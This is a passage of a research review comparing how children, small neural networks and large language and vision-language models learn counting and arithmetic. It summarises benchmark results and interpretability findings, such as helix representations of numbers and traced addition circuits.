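The model's progress on Give-N resembled children's in some ways. It learned to give one object first, then two, though two stayed 10 to 25 percentage points behind for most of training. Three and four improved almost together, and the numbers from five up improved as a group, slowly at first and then faster. After about epoch 18, the model improved faster on all numbers above two. Hein and Diepold caution that this may not reflect any grasp of an underlying principle. Giving seven objects includes every movement needed to give three, so the model got more practice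 with the routines for small numbers. Longer sequences also offer more chances to make a mistake.

The model learned the other counting tasks in the same order that psychologists had found in children for the numbers six to ten. It first learned to recite the numbers, then to count objects in a row, then objects it could move, then scattered objects, then to give a set, and finally to choose a set of a given size. It also learned "more" before "fewer", as children were expected to.

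The model learned most tasks with digits and number words before it could compare two sets of objects, whereas children usually compare sets first. Matching identical digits was the first digit task that children mastered and one of the last for the model. For the model, saying a number word meant activating a single output, while matching digits required a long series of movements. The order in which it learned the tasks depended largely on their length and variety, which differ for a simulated hand and a child.

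Hein and Diepold also trained a version of the model without any tasks involving number words or digits. It compared two sets as well as the full model did, but was worse at sorting sets by size (64% correct against 83%) and needed more layers of processing to work out how large a set was. Researchers found a broadly similar pattern among people with few number words, who can compare quantities but have trouble with large exact ones. The comparison is loose because removing those tasks also removed much of the model's practice at going through objects one by one and handling several sets at once.

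### Learning what comes next

Dulberg and colleagues built the successor function into their counting module. In *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, Gupta and Varma (2023) tested whether a network could learn it from examples. They trained small networks to output N + 1 for each N from 0 to 98, holding back a random fifth of the examples for testing. They ran two versions 25 times each.

In the first version, each number had its own input and output units, like words in a memorised list. The network learned every training example but got none of the test examples right in any run. If "36, 37" is missing from the training data, the input unit for 36 is never active during training, so the network learns nothing about what should follow it.

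The second version represented a number by its digits, with ten input units for the tens digit and ten for the ones digit. It was right on 93% of the training examples and 24% of the test examples. Its internal vectors for consecutive numbers were less similar when the tens digit changed, as from 29 to 30, than when only the ones digit changed. The changes in these vectors from 9 to 10, from 19 to 20 and so on also pointed in roughly the same direction, so the network had learned some of what these transitions have in common.

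But 24% is a poor result for a network that received the tens and ones already separated. For most of the numbers, it only had to keep the tens digit and add one to the ones digit, and it had practised each of those changes many times with other numbers. Children who used a rule to work out what follows "mobi-seven" in an invented language did better, although they also had trouble with many items.

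Gupta and Varma then introduced the numbers gradually, 20 at a time, as a child's count list grows. The network kept improving on the small numbers while it learned larger ones. It never learned 81 to 99 well, even with extra training. The representation thus helped, but didn't by itself lead the network to a rule that every number has a successor.

### Robots that count

Some researchers think that pointing and touching help children count, and have tested the idea with robots. In *A robot that counts like a child*, Pecyna, Cangelosi and Di Nuovo (2020) used images and joint positions from iCub, a child-like robot, to train a network to count up to ten table-tennis balls while pointing at them. The network learned to point and to recite the numbers from 1 to 10 before it learned to count.

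*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) makes a stronger claim about development. The researchers trained a recurrent network on data from a robot arm that visited up to ten objects in turn, with a camera on its wrist. The network had to give the final count and predict the position of the arm's joints. With a tenth of the training data, the best version of the network counted correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a network that used only images.

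This comparison exaggerates the advantage. Both of those networks had already been trained to recognise objects, which helped the robot's network and hurt the other. Without that training, the figures were 90.1% for the robot's network and 75.4% to 77.9% for the image-only networks. The image-only networks also lacked the recurrent part that processes a sequence step by step. If a sequence with seven objects has seven steps, as the paper's description suggests, a recurrent network could find the answer by keeping track of the steps, without identifying the objects.

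The researchers also shuffled the joint positions so that the movements no longer matched the images. Accuracy (96.6%) and the shape of the learning curve barely changed, so the benefit did not come from information about which object the arm was pointing to. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that predicting movements acts as a constraint that helps the network learn. A child whose pointing had no relation to the objects would presumably not get the same benefit.

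One study compares a neural network's progress with that of children who move from subset-knower to cardinal-principle knower. The network learned "one", then "two", then "three", and it almost always failed with numbers it had not yet learned. But it continued one number at a time through the rest of the range, so it reproduced the subset-knower stages but not the shift to cardinal-principle knower.

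Small numbers were also more common in the training data, and Shangguan and colleagues accept that this may have influenced the order. They found the same order when they presented the largest numbers first within each epoch, but the network had already trained on every number by the end of the first of the 250 epochs.

### What the researchers built in

All of these counting networks started with more than random weights and raw experience. In Dulberg and colleagues' study, the most important addition was the counting module. Giving it a count list was reasonable, since children also learn one early. But the module had also learned to produce the next number from any point in the list, and it supplied each number at the right moment, whereas subset-knowers rarely use their list when asked for a number of objects. Evaluations of much larger systems can include similar help. In *Give the Model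 a Finger* (2026), the testing software keeps the number words in order for vision-language models.

The order of lessons was another form of help. Dulberg and colleagues asked their networks for "two" only once they could handle "one", while children hear all the small number words from the beginning. The researchers mention that networks also learned the smaller numbers first without this lesson order, but they don't show those results. The lesson order therefore may not explain why the networks learned the numbers in sequence, but it could still affect how quickly they learned each number after the previous one.

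The separate memory is harder to judge. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023), a review whose authors include all three from the 2021 study, argues that it succeeds because it separates a role, such as "the number to stop at", from whatever number currently fills it. The decision-making part of the network then depends on how things relate to each other and not on what they are. The paper suggests that the human brain may have a similar arrangement, possibly involving the hippocampus, but acknowledges that some people with hippocampal damage can still reason abstractly.

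The counting experiment supports this only in part, because Dulberg and colleagues had relaxed the separation. Their network could also use the number embeddings directly, as the LSTM did, but it still learned to rely on its memory. So complete separation is not necessary, at least for this task. The network did need an operation for comparing the current count with the requested number. Working out this comparison is a large part of what a child must do to use counting to produce a set. When the researchers supplied only this comparison, in a simplified design, the network learned the task easily. The memory also provided the comparison, but the network had to learn how to use it.

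The network also received its objects already separated, in 40 locations that it could access all at once. It had no equivalent of the limit on parallel individuation, which is central to Carey's theory. Its turning point near four must therefore have had a different cause. Perhaps, as Dulberg and colleagues propose, learning one general procedure had become easier than learning another number separately.

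### The same curve from different mechanisms

Many kinds of learner master small numbers first, so that order is weak evidence about mechanism. Even the speed-up after the first few numbers can arise without any new idea. If a learner counts out objects one by one and performs each step correctly with probability p, it will give N objects correctly with probability pᴺ. To be right 66% of the time, it needs a p of at least 0.66 for one object, 0.81 for two, 0.87 for three and 0.90 for four, but only 0.96 for ten. If p rises at a constant rate, the learner will reach 66% for one object well before two, and then for the larger numbers in quick succession. But p may rise more slowly as it approaches 1, which would spread the larger numbers out again. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how fast a single skill improves, as well as on whether the learner discovers something.

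Mistakes can distinguish these explanations better than the curve can. A learner whose only problem was an occasional slip would usually be off by one or two, whereas subset-knowers typically grab a handful. Dulberg and colleagues plotted how often each network was right, which doesn't show whether its early mistakes were near misses or handfuls. They also scored the networks more leniently than researchers usually score children, because a network lost no credit for "two" if it also gave two objects for "five".

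Transfer to other tasks would be a further test. Bilingual children who can count out sets in one language can generally do so in the other, so a comparable network should be able to switch to a second list of number symbols with little new practice. Dulberg and colleagues planned to train their network on several tasks, including the unit task. Many children who have just learned to count out sets fail the unit task, so a network that followed their path should at first fail it too.

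## How large models behave on number tasks

Researchers designed the small networks' training around counting, whereas large models learn from enormous collections of text, often with pictures. Large models can also follow instructions in ordinary language, so researchers can test them much as they test children, by asking a question and recording the answer. Developers replace these models every few months, so a limit measured in one model may not hold for the next.

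### Rating how similar two numbers are

Psychologists often study a concept by asking people how similar two examples of it are. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used this method with six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rated every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). Every number in this range is a single token in these models, so differences in how the models split numbers into tokens can't explain the results.

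The researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first treats numbers as quantities on a logarithmic scale, like the one that describes the approximate number system:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The second measure, Levenshtein distance, treats numbers as strings of characters. It is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into the other.

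The measures can disagree, as they do about whether 231 or 357 is more similar to 331:

| Pair | Difference | Logarithmic distance | Characters to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 and 231 | 100 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 331 and 357 | 26 | 0.07 | 2 |

The number 331 is much closer to 357 than to 231 in quantity, but it is closer to 231 in spelling because only the first digit differs. Suppose a rater turned each distance into a similarity score between 0 and 1 and averaged the two. The pair 331 and 231 would score 0.70 for quantity and 0.67 for spelling, an average of 0.68. The pair 331 and 357 would score 0.93 and 0.33, an average of 0.63. The rater would wrongly choose 231 as the closer number.

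A weighted mix of logarithmic distance and spelling explained about 73% of the variance in the models' ratings. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61%, and spelling alone 21%. These shares overlap because numbers of similar size often share digits, so adding spelling to logarithmic distance explained only about 12 percentage points more. Labelling the numbers as integers in programming notation reduced the influence of spelling but didn't remove it. Writing the numbers in base 4 increased spelling's influence in two of the three models tested. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share that spelling alone explained rose from 11% to 37%.

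To test whether spelling also affects decisions, the researchers told the models that they needed a compound at a certain concentration and asked which of two test tubes was closer. For example, the target might be 331 and the tubes 231, which is spelled more like the target, and 357, which is closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar spelling 37% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

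GPT-4o almost never made this mistake, yet spelling alone explained 36% of the variance in its similarity ratings, more than three times as much as for Llama 3.1 70B. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will confuse spelling with quantity in tasks where the difference matters. "How similar are 100 and 200?" is ambiguous, and someone who understands both numbers perfectly might still mention that they look alike. Marjieh and colleagues compared the models with a formula based on human psychology, not with people's answers to the same question, so the study doesn't show how much people would use spelling.

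The researchers also trained two probes on the vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B. One predicted the logarithmic distance between two numbers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. The other predicted spelling distance with a correlation of 0.65, but its predictions also had a correlation of 0.53 with logarithmic distance. The vectors thus contained both kinds of information, partly mixed together. The study did not include the newer models that reason at length before answering.

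### Counting items in a text

Knowing that 331 is close to 357 doesn't require being able to count to either number. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) gave language models a version of the Give-N task, such as writing the letter A ten times. They also tested the reverse task, reporting how many times a letter or word appeared in a list. The correct numbers were the multiples of ten from 10 to 100.

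The instructions told the models to count with visible marks or numbers, to count only "in your mind", or not to count at all, or else didn't mention counting. The ban on counting resembles the experiments in which people tap a finger while repeating a word. The table shows the average error across both tasks, as a percentage of the correct number:

| Model | Told to count visibly | No instruction | Told to count mentally | Told not to count |
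|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 69% | 103% | 132% |
| QwQ-32B | 138% | 171% | 90% | 79% |

When told to count visibly while writing a list, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in any valid response. When the models weren't told to count, the researchers found systematic counting in only one response across all of them. The models resemble subset-knowers, children who can count but rarely do so when asked for a number of objects. The resemblance is less certain for models that reason before they answer, because they may have counted in text that the researchers didn't see.

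Unlike children, the models did better at producing a given number of items than at saying how many there were. A model producing items can number each one as it writes ("1. Q", "2. Q") and stop at the right number. A list it is given has no such numbers, so the model has to copy it first. GPT-4.1 once copied out a row of the letter u and correctly counted 32 in its copy. Every original list had a multiple of ten items, so it must have made the mistake while copying.

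Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far 205 models could count identical items. They gave each model increasingly long strings of a repeated item and defined its capacity as the length up to which it usually gave the exact number. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

These failures don't look like those of an approximate number system, whose errors would grow gradually with the number of items. Instead, the models' accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items increased by about a tenth of the model's capacity. Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were often exactly 100 too low, like those of a person who counts correctly but loses track of the hundreds.

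The models also count some symbols better than others, whereas a learner with Gelman and Gallistel's abstraction principle (that anything can be counted) should count them all equally well. One model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Longer reasoning didn't generally help either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. They explain that notes help a model only if it can find its place again, and one letter in a row of identical letters looks like any other. A model that can run a program avoids the problem. Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 write code to count letters or words. GPT-5 wrote a program that could handle both in only 11 of 30 attempts, but 10 of those 11 made no errors.

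### Counting objects in pictures

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. A vision encoder turns each picture into vectors, which a language model uses to produce an answer. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven freely available models on 10,800 artificial pictures of apples, butterflies, human figures and simplified versions of them.

The four best models were right 95% of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20 and 52% for 20 to 100. Above 50, all seven models tended to underestimate. The four best did slightly better when the researchers kept the total area of the objects constant, so they weren't just judging how much of the picture the objects covered.

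This pattern resembles exact recognition of small sets combined with estimation of larger ones, but the test can't show that the models count exactly beyond the smallest numbers. The models chose from twelve options: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. A model could therefore recognise 29 objects by estimating well enough to rule out 18 and 46. The errors also didn't follow Weber's law closely, since the average error rose from about 4% of the number for 5 to 20 objects to about 17% for 20 to 100.

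Several causes may contribute to such errors. According to *GeoScope* (2026), Che and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart as the number of objects grows. It also cites Alzahrani and colleagues, who found that models sometimes rely on what they have learned about a kind of object even when the picture contradicts it.

The newest models do much better on everyday pictures. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), updated in November, includes questions such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack (answer: 22) or how many workers are standing or kneeling on a steel grid (8). Claude Fable 5.2 was right 92.8% of the time when allowed to reason at length, and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1%. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 52.7%, according to Roboflow's *Gemini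 2.5 Pro vs Gemma 4 26B A4B* (2026).

The general claim that AI models can't count objects is therefore out of date. But the benchmark seems to have only about 74 pictures, since its scores change in steps of about 1.35 percentage points. The correct answers in the published examples range only from 4 to 22, so it doesn't show how the newest models would do with a hundred objects.

### Giving a model a finger

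A score shows how often a model is right but not how it reached its answers. *Give the Model a Finger* made part of that process visible by letting nine vision-language models place numbered tags on a picture. The model gave coordinates, the software drew tags there and returned the marked picture, and the model could then add more tags or answer. The software didn't detect any objects itself.

The researchers first measured each model's counting range without tags, which they defined as the largest number of dots up to which it was exactly right at least 80% of the time, after smoothing the results. They report that all nine were at or near perfect accuracy up to four dots. Beyond that, the models varied enormously:

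| Model | Counting range | Typical pointing error, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side | Correct on dot pictures without tags | Correct with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 1.6 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 10.7 | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 33.9 | 72% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 5.1 | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 8.7 | 48% | 36% |
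| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 40.4 | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 11.9 | 52% | 38% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 29.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 34.1 | 66% | 50% |

Some of the ranges are imprecise. Grok 4.20's range of 3 seems low given its near-perfect accuracy up to four, and its margin of error runs from 3 to 20. The high scores also followed extended reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced a median of 480 tokens of hidden reasoning before answering, and 3,146 for pictures with 150 dots. All nine models did worse on crowded photographs, and even the best were right only about 20% of the time with 61 to 80 objects.

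To score the tags, the researchers used the counting principles that Gelman and Gallistel proposed for children. A program knew where each object was and matched tags to objects:

- **One tag per object.** A tag was on target, a duplicate (a second tag on the same object) or a phantom (a tag on nothing). An object without a tag was an omission.
- **Cardinality.** The model's answer should equal the number of tags.
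- **Order irrelevance.** The answer should be the same whichever object the model starts with.

In one example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags on a photograph of 25 apples, each tag on an apple, and answered 24. Its answer matched the number of tags, as the cardinality principle requires, but it had missed an apple. A test that recorded only the final answer couldn't distinguish this counting error from a bad estimate.

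Tagging rarely raised accuracy. It clearly helped only Flash-Lite on dot pictures and only Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs with two to ten objects, where that model improved from 66% to 79%. Poor aim was one cause. In a picture 1,000 pixels high and wide, GPT-5 mini's on-target tags were typically about 40 pixels from the object's centre, and many others landed on no object. Its answer also often didn't match its tags. In crowded photographs, the models with better aim erred mainly by skipping objects and rarely tagged one twice. Skipping is also the more common of these two mistakes in children.

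The models rarely corrected their tags either. Flash-Lite placed a second round in only 17% of cases. When the software asked whether it had missed anything, Flash-Lite tended to make a new estimate instead of checking the picture, and removing the question raised its accuracy from 40% to 46%. The researchers also had some models list the objects' coordinates without seeing any tags. This worked at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons, so seeing the tags gave the models little extra help.

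The models that placed tags most accurately used them to answer. When the software secretly removed a tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it 84% of the time, and its final answer usually equalled the number of tags in the picture. With tags, Flash-Lite counted evenly spaced dots better than clustered ones (90% against 71%), as children do, but without tags it did better on clustered dots (67% against 51%). Tagging apparently replaced estimation with something more like counting, even though most of the models tagged poorly.

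To test order irrelevance, the researchers had four models tag the same 68 dot pictures from top left to bottom right and then in reverse. Flash-Lite gave the same answer both times for only 44% of the pictures. When it repeated the same order, its answers matched 65% of the time, so reversing the order accounted for about 22 percentage points of the disagreement. Reversing accounted for about 52 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, about 15 for Qwen3-VL-32B and less than one for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

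Flash-Lite was worse at working backwards, which caused part of the effect. The researchers therefore turned the pictures upside down and had the model work in the normal direction, which reversed the order in which it reached the dots without lowering its accuracy. Its answers still differed from its original answers about 10 percentage points more often than when it repeated the same task, probably because a model that skips dots will skip different ones along a different path. Children who count correctly but lose their place could show the same effect, so the effect doesn't prove that a model lacks the principle.

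### Proving theorems but miscounting objects

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written out every step in a form a computer could check. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August, with only occasional guidance from a researcher. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the finished proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

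The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the same theorem, said the result reveals nothing new about mathematics. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, but writing it out still required them to reason correctly about whole numbers and far more abstract objects through thousands of linked steps.

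The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Closely related models still miscount. Claude Fable 5 loses count after 317 identical items, and Claude Fable 5.2 gets the count wrong in about one in fourteen of Roboflow's photographs. The contrast exists within one family of models, so it isn't just a difference between strong and weak ones.

One reason a model can prove theorems about numbers and still miscount objects is that the proofs don't require it to find any objects. The proof assistant Lean defines the natural numbers by a starting point, zero, and a successor operation, much as Dedekind and Peano did. A proof can then cover every natural number by following rules for symbols. To count apples, a model has to locate each one and keep track of which it has already counted, and theorems about successors don't help it do that.

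Lean also checks each proof and rejects any invalid step, so an agent can fail many times and keep only the steps that pass. A model that reports 24 apples has no similar check on its answer.

The other difference is how well the work can be recorded. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, helped to build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me stores the theorem statements in a network that shows which depend on which, so an agent can look up what remains to be proved. Each theorem in this record has its own statement, whereas identical letters or dots differ only in position. This fits Dai and Fan's explanation of why reasoning doesn't help with counting.

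Children learn these tasks in the opposite order. They learn to count out sets before they start school and formal proof many years later, if at all. They can keep track of a few objects from infancy but need years of teaching to manipulate mathematical symbols. A large model learns from more mathematical text than any person could read, and developers often train it further on problems whose answers a program can check.

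A more direct comparison also suggests that different tasks are hard for models and for children. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had done. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the analysis right. Compared with the models as a group, though, children did relatively better at addition and relatively worse at fractions. All the models were close to chance at recognising rotated shapes.

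These studies compare how difficult tasks are for finished models, not the order in which a model learned them.

### What the answers leave undecided

A wrong count doesn't show which step failed. Fu and colleagues trained probes on each layer of their models and could read the number of objects from early layers of the vision encoder, even in models that answered badly. The better and worse models differed mainly in the later layers of the language model. Dai and Fan likewise found information about the number of items inside six models, although past a model's limit no layer they examined held the exact count. A model can therefore represent roughly how many objects there are and still fail to report it. Similarly, the American adults who failed to match sets when prevented from counting still had a concept of number.

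A correct count is just as hard to interpret. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote a list without visible counting, Hou and colleagues found internal activity that changed steadily with each item, like an accumulating total. The model was far more accurate when it numbered the items, but this pattern mostly disappeared. They suggest that it was then producing each number from the one before. If so, the more accurate method relied less on any internal sense of quantity and resembled the counting of a child who only follows a routine.

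None of these counting tests checked whether a model could apply the number word for one set to a second, matching set, as Carey and Barner suggest doing with children. A model that passed such a test might only be repeating a rule about equal sets that it had read many times, which is very unlikely with a four-year-old.

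## What researchers find inside language models

Psychologists have to infer what happens in a child's mind from the child's behavior. Researchers who have a language model's weights can record every vector it computes while producing an answer. They can also change a vector partway through and let the model continue. Outsiders can do this only when developers publish the weights, so most of the evidence comes from models with one to eight billion weights, which are much less capable than the strongest current models.

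### Reading a vector and changing it

Probes can estimate quantities such as a number's size, as well as sort numbers into even and odd. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used probes to predict a number's base-2 logarithm, which is 3 for the number 8 and 10 for 1,024.

A probe with one weight for each of a vector's 4,096 entries can fit a few dozen numbers perfectly, almost regardless of what the vectors contain. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a probe to 26 numbers and got a perfect fit at every layer, so the fit could not show which layer mattered.

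A probe can also miss things because it tests only for the property the researcher chose. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model tracks its position in a line of text. They made little progress at first because they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use the age for anything. Testing for use requires an intervention, and a common one is activation patching. With the sum 36 + 59, it works like this:

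1. Run the model on "36 + 59 =" and save the vector for 36 at some layer.
2. Run it on another sum, such as "21 + 59 =", and note the score it gives to 95, a raw number that the model later converts into a probability.
3. Run the second sum again, but replace the vector for 21 with the saved vector for 36, and let the remaining layers work as usual.
4. Measure how much the score for 95 has risen.

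If the score rises, the later layers use something in that vector. To find out what they use, the researcher can replace the saved vector with a reconstruction that contains only one property, such as the number's size. If the reconstruction works as well as the original, it contains what the later layers use. Researchers also delete part of a vector (ablation) or push it towards a chosen value (steering).

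Interventions can also give misleading results. An altered vector may be unlike anything the model normally computes. And if changing a vector along one direction has no effect, later layers may still use the same information in some other way.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models had to give each answer immediately, as a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

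The researchers first recorded GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer. The numbers 0 to 99 lay roughly in a straight line along the direction in which their vectors varied most. The vectors also contained strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The period-10 pattern tracks the last digit, and the period-2 pattern tracks whether a number is odd or even. These repeating patterns, called Fourier features, are common in language models, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) looks for their causes in how the models are trained.

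Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the repeating patterns in one formula. The vector for a number a is approximately C times B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

- B(a) is a list of nine values calculated from the number. The first is its size, a. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, which the numbers go round once every T steps.
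- C is a table of coefficients, the same for every number, that turns the nine values into a vector with thousands of entries.

A single circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers use four circles that share one line, and call the result a generalised helix. They included the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

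To find C, they reduced the vectors to the 100 directions in which they varied most, a technique called principal component analysis (PCA), and then used linear regression. They judged the fit mainly by patching. The table shows how much GPT-J's score for the right sum rose, at the best layer, when they inserted different versions of the vector for a:

| Inserted vector | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
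| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Helix: the line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The main PCA directions | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real vector, so its nine values contain most of the information about a that GPT-J uses when it adds. Deleting the helix from the vector did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

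The helix did nearly as well when the task was to subtract 23. But it did worse than the PCA directions at dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the vectors must contain information about numbers that the formula leaves out.

### Adding 36 and 59

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, as on a clock face. On the circle with a period of 10, each step of one is a turn of 36°. Ten steps make a full turn, so a number's last digit determines its position. The number 36 lies at 6 × 36° = 216°, and 59 lies at 9 × 36° = 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or five steps, so the sum of 36 and 59 ends in 5.

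The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | Angle per step | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is about 95 |

The three small circles can't distinguish 95 from 85 or 105. To tell them apart, the model also needs an estimate of the sum that is accurate to within four. Either the circle with a period of 100 or the line can provide it.

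The largest circle could in principle give the exact answer by itself, since 342° is 95 steps of 3.6°. But a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with a period of 2, those neighbours are on the opposite side from 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this with people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules. In a preliminary test, they found that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it added along the line.

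They also worked out roughly where GPT-J does each step. Every layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the end of the question. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

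The researchers couldn't find where the model performs the rotation, though it might use an identity such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may use other methods as well.

### A rough route and an exact one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, and followed how these features influenced one another. The model used two routes at once. One route computed the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The other estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near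 92. The two results combined to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

This is much like the helix, which represents the last digit exactly and the size roughly. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar division that Zhou and colleagues found in a version of GPT-2 they had trained further. Slowly repeating waves approximated the size of the answer, and quickly repeating ones handled remainders, such as the last digit.

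The accounts differ on how a model finds the last digit of a sum. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the step looked like a memorised table of one-digit sums, whereas the other account describes a rotation. The difference may come partly from the methods, since one is designed to find separate features and the other fits smooth curves.

The feature for 6 plus 9 also had an effect outside written sums. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

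When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the one, then add the tens. The tracing showed no such steps. The model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and had learned to add by a separate process. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of how it calculates, even when they describe arithmetic correctly.

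### Months added as numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Language models also represent the months on a circle, and a probe finds this circle in the vectors for "August" in layer after layer, but the model doesn't calculate the answer by moving round it.

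The researchers showed this by patching between different kinds of question. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they moved the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. At the end of the question, where the model computes the answer, the circle of months appeared only after the model had done the sum.

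The model computed the sum using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although months repeat every 12. In one layer, 28 neurons, the individual units of an MLP, did most of the adding. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 distinguish odd sums from even ones. Deleting those two made the model more likely to choose an answer next to the correct one.

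Feucht and colleagues also steered the model by moving the sum to a new position on the circles. For example, changing 7 to 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July" when asked which month is four months after March. This worked only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the account compelling but, for this reason, incomplete.

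### One method or many

Levy and Geva (2025) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent each digit of a number separately, on its own circle, rather than the number as a whole. The circle for the ones digit would then look just like the helix's circle with a period of 10. But the position on the tens digit's circle would stay the same from 30 to 39 and then jump, while the position on the helix's largest circle moves 3.6° each time the number increases by 1. A digit code would help explain why some models confuse numbers that share most of their digits, such as 231 and 331.

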